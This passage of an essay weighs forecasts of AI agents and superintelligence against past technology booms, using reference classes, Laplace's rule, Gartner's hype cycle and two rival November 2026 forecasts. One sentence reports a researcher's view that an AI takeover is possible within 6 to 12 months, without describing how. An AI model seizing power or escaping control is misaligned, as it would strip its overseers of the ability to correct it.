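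His own examples are also hard to assign to a single ending. He classes the internet as an explosion, though its investors went through plenty of disillusionment around 2000. He classes expert systems as a disillusionment, but he also describes how their rules became a feature of database software, which sounds a lot like realism. The classification depends partly on when it is made, so in the middle of a boom the three endings describe what might happen but don't help anyone predict which one will.

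Senator, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, thought the release had made people more sceptical that larger models would lead to AGI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, using four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These results make it much harder to treat GPT-5 as a sign that progress was ending. They are weaker evidence of whether companies will be disappointed, because a model can improve quickly while its customers struggle to use it.

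### Which past cases are similar enough?

Forecasters call this the reference-class problem. Any new technology belongs to many groups at once, and a forecast based on past cases depends on which group the forecaster chooses. Agents could reasonably go with any of these:

| Past case | What agents have in common with it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CASE tools | They produce software from a description | Supported about a tenth of a typical department's work |
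| Compilers for high-level languages | They let people program in terms further from the machine | By most accounts, made programmers at least five times as productive |
| Relational databases | One product serves many kinds of business | Became the standard way to store corporate data |
| The internet | People can start using it without waiting for their whole company | Transformed much of the economy, with a crash on the way |

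People who compare agents to CASE tools will expect disappointment, while those who compare them to compilers will expect a large gain in productivity and probably plenty of work left for programmers. Neither comparison is absurd, and people tend to pick the one that fits what they already believe.

Forecasts of superintelligence may need a different set of precedents. As Muehlhauser concluded, the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful programs, so the closer precedents are earlier forecasts. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start an "explosion" of scientific progress in about 1978.

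A fairer method is to ask why the old technologies succeeded or failed, and compare agents with them on those points. Agents share three features that helped databases spread: many customers share the cost of maintenance, skills transfer between companies, and the technology has many uses. But agents are closer to expert systems in how hard their results are to check, since a program can pass every test and still not be what the customer wanted.

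This method narrows disagreement but doesn't produce a single answer, because people will disagree about which causes mattered most. A sceptic who relies on CASE has to argue that the difficulty of checking results will limit agents more than the other differences help them, and people can investigate that claim.

Memory also distorts the choice of which past technologies to compare with AI agents. People remember compilers and databases because programmers still use them, and AI winters because they make a good story. Hardly anyone remembers a tool that sold moderately well for six years. A proper reference class would include every technology that looked promising before anyone knew how it would turn out.

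### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether agents will eventually do most of the work of ordinary software teams. She counts five earlier technologies that people expected to do this, all of which failed. (The number five is only for illustration.) Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of success next time as

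(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of past cases and *s* the number of successes. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every possible success rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in five cases, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%.

The forecaster also has evidence about the agents themselves. Suppose this evidence is ten times as likely if agents will succeed as if they will fail. For example, she might expect to see it in half of the cases that succeed but in only one in twenty of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds were 1 to 6, so they become 10 to 6, and the chance of success rises to 10/16, or about 63%.

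Both the past cases and the strength of the evidence are open to dispute:

| Past cases counted | Chance before the evidence | If the evidence is twice as likely under success | If it is ten times as likely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Twenty failures | 5% | 9% | 32% |
| Five failures | 14% | 25% | 63% |
| One failure | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| Five failures and three successes | 40% | 57% | 87% |

Someone might count the five failures as one because the cases were not independent. Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation project belonged to the same boom and shared many people and assumptions, so counting them separately exaggerates how much we know. Someone else might add compilers, relational databases and the internet as successes. A sceptic could reach twenty failures by including every programming tool whose advertisements promised too much.

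The strength of the evidence is just as uncertain. Rising sales deserve little weight, because worldwide sales of CASE tools almost quadrupled in the three years before that market faded. Usage deserves more weight. Agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, and no failed programming tool is known to have come close to that level of use. Still, a sceptic can fairly reply that every boom has something new about it, and that people usually decide which difference matters after they have seen it.

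Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Better test scores, more pull requests and higher revenue may all result from a single improvement in the models. If each seems ten times more likely if agents succeed than if they fail, treating them as independent would wrongly raise the odds of success a thousandfold. Forecasters who agree with each other may also be relying on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent people who changed their forecasts in November after reading one METR report about AI research at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached these views independently.

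Perhaps the biggest flaw in the calculation is that it allows only success or failure. If agents did a third of the work, they would count as a failure, yet they would have changed programming far more than CASE did. A forecast of the share of work agents will do would be more informative than a chance of success, though there are even fewer past cases to estimate it from.

The arithmetic is still useful for finding out why people disagree. Two people who reach 9% and 87% might have the same information about agents but count different predecessors, or they might agree about history but interpret the GitHub figures differently. They would need different evidence to settle each of these disagreements.

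### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Many people rely on the hype cycle instead of choosing past cases to compare with agents. The consultancy Gartner introduced the cycle in the 1990s, and its stages are the innovation trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity. If every technology went through these stages, a forecaster would only need to know which one agents had reached.

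Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, compared the hype cycle curve with Gartner's own reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and electricity generation from gasified coal), they also counted news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and recommended that Gartner use a mathematical model to measure where a technology stood.

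Six years later, in *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's databases for technologies that had followed the curve, and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype, with its peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but study it within other models of how technologies develop. The two papers share an author and both rely on Gartner's records, so they should not count as independent tests.

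*Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot" between them. How well a field withstands disappointment depends partly on how expectations at different levels affect one another. For instance, people may lose faith in one product but still believe in the field.

The Economist tried to measure how common the full cycle is, using Gartner's data to extend a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany. Only about a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that reached despondency, six in ten never recovered.

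If four in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough recovered, and these were a fifth of all the technologies, then about half must have fallen into it. The other half never had the supposedly typical slump. For a technology that does slump, the usual reassurance that a productive plateau comes next is wrong more often than right.

These figures are also a better starting point than five invented failures, because Gartner listed the technologies before anyone knew the results. The share that came into wide use is more than a fifth, since that fraction counts only the technologies that went through a slump first. Starting from a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, evidence that is ten times as likely if a technology succeeds as if it fails would raise the chance to 71%. But Gartner chooses technologies that are already attracting attention, and "widespread adoption" is much easier to achieve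 than doing most of a software team's work.

It is also hard to say where AI is on the hype curve. Senator thought generative AI was approaching the peak. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* placed it in the trough, and reported that companies were struggling with scattered data, old computer systems and a shortage of technical staff. Buyers of expert systems and CASE tools would have recognised all three problems.

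A study in *Electronic Commerce Research* found no trough, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade. Juan Pablo Mora-López and colleagues looked at venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage. Media attention fluctuated and traffic dipped in mid-2023, perhaps because universities were on holiday, but overall growth stayed strong.

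That is good evidence against the claim that generative AI had already slumped, but weak evidence about whether it will. Investment and attention rise in a boom whatever comes afterwards, so the same indicators would have looked healthy for expert systems in 1985.

The hype cycle isn't much help with forecasting when experts can place the same technology before the peak, in the trough or nowhere on the curve. It is also hard to disprove, because a believer can say that a technology that hasn't recovered is still in the trough, and that one that never slumped hasn't reached its peak. Stand-alone expert systems never recovered, while rules inside product configurators became ordinary business software. The hype cycle fits that history only if someone decides in advance whether the two are the same technology.

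Gartner's specific forecasts are more useful because people will be able to check them. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to do so within two years. It also expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. Both expectations could come true, since a company that cancels four in ten projects will still have deployed agents.

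The first two figures are close to those from the Butler Cox Foundation's 1987 survey, in which 13% of responding organisations had a working expert system and another 62% had one that was not yet in operation. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the similarity doesn't mean agents will go the same way. But little can be learned from companies' plans, because most companies can be preparing to use a technology shortly before the market for it collapses.

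### Two views published on the same day

On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different accounts of what to expect from AI. One was the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The other was three researchers who think organisations will change much more slowly than AI does.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecast also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

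Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's report on Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI (about 2 to the power 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

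They then estimated the arrival date in several ways, including these:

| Method | Estimated arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
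| Run the project's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The argument behind these dates has no real parallel in the 1980s. XCON saved Digital a great deal of money, but it did not help anyone build a better expert system. If agents speed up AI research, they help produce better agents, which can speed up the research further. This could happen inside one company, even if most others had barely begun to use agents. Evidence that ordinary firms adopt tools slowly is therefore a weak objection to this forecast.

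The AI Futures Project also avoids one of the worst habits of the 1980s, making forecasts that nobody could score, such as Arthur D. Little's about "thinking" computers. It defines its milestones, dates them, and checks its own record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July as more data came in.

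On the most generous count, the AI market took eight years to reach the size INPUT had forecast it would reach in five, which is 63% of the predicted pace. The expert-system companies were in serious trouble by then, so falling behind schedule by that much doesn't show whether a boom will last.

The project's forecasts have also moved a good deal:

- In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had.
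- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates only slightly earlier. They also admitted that nobody knew what length of task an AI would have to manage before it counted as an Automated Coder.
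- In November, the project expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, and far better than what most market analysts did. But such large changes within a year suggest that the real uncertainty is wider than any one of the forecasts implies. The February 2027 estimate also comes from the model whose predictions METR's report had just contradicted. Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that they have not yet worked out why.

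A lot depends on the 1.7-fold speedup. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. In the roughly 14 months from early November 2026 to the end of 2027, a steady 1.7-fold speedup would produce 24 months of progress at the old rate, but a 1.2-fold speedup would produce only 17. The methods are also not independent, since several use figures about one company. Some of those figures are employees' own estimates, which can be wrong, as in METR's first trial, where developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

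Tadepalli (2026) raises two other objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He thinks some of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from having more computing power for experiments, in which case AI accounts for less of it. He also argues that METR's report has no bearing on the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expect that step to be slow usually say that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which faster work inside an AI company may not provide. Tadepalli takes the report's evidence seriously, and an explanation of it he wrote earlier largely confirmed its findings.

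His second objection has a parallel in XCON, which succeeded at Digital partly because the task suited it so well and the company could afford to maintain it. Anthropic is also an unusually favourable place to use agents, because it makes them, its staff are expert users, and much of its work is on software that a computer can test. A hospital or an insurance company may get much less from the same model.

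In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start from that gap between what AI can do and what organisations get from it. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects more than capability does. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" did not mean unimportant.

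Kapoor and colleagues' best example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators could work differently. This is more careful than predicting that bureaucracy will stop AI, because it allows that people may be able to remove some bottlenecks. The review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found in software companies may be one of them.

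They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. If agents cannot do open-ended research, the feedback may be weaker than the AI Futures Project assumes in its models. This is only a first result and applies to the agents they tested. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

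Kapoor and colleagues do not mistake a good test result, such as MYCIN's, for everyday use. But they may overestimate how long the bottlenecks of 2026 will last. The share of GitHub pull requests started by agents more than doubled between March and September, so organisations can change quickly when employees can adopt a tool on their own. Their theses also include no dates or amounts, which makes them hard to score, because however fast AI spreads, someone can always say that it would have spread faster without bottlenecks.

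| | Capability | Independence | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team, probably in 2027 | Included in the milestone, since AI would do the research without people | Mostly left out; a company only has to prefer the AI, not dismiss anyone |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Continues to improve quickly, most clearly where results are easy to verify | Agents cannot yet do open-ended research alone | Slower than capability, because people and organisations have to change |
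| Gartner | No longer the main concern for companies | Limited until companies can monitor and control agents | From 17% of organisations to over 60% in two years, if plans hold |

The two November accounts therefore contradict each other less than their tone suggests. AI could outperform the best researchers in 2027 while most hospitals carried on much as before. The two accounts differ mainly on whether agents can take over open-ended research, and whether AI that powerful would remove the other bottlenecks itself. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who assume it would.

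### The danger of dismissing a real change

People who learned from the 1980s to distrust every bold forecast can underestimate new technology. Ben Shneiderman's doubts about typing requests to a computer in plain English were reasonable in 1997, but anyone who still relied on them in 2023 would have missed what language models could do.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

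Todd includes his own March 2025 forecasts, which were also too low even though critics accused him at the time of believing company hype. But eighteen months is a short period, and he was scoring AI progress rather than what customers gained from it. A delay of up to three times the forecast is also less impressive for a ten-year forecast than for a six-month one.

Revenue has not always kept pace with AI capability. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. If so, OpenAI's sales fell short of expectations while AI progress beat most forecasts. Observers would then have underrated the technology if they judged it by sales, or overrated the business if they judged it by test scores.

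A low probability can be high enough to act on. Suppose a software company could spend $1 million now on better automated tests and reviewer training, and that this would prevent a $10 million loss if agents go on to do most software work. On average, the spending pays for itself if the chance of that happening is above one in ten. A manager who counts five past failures and gives the new evidence no weight would estimate the chance at one in seven, which is still high enough to justify the spending. If the potential loss were only $3 million, the chance would have to be above one in three, and the manager would need to decide which past cases to count.
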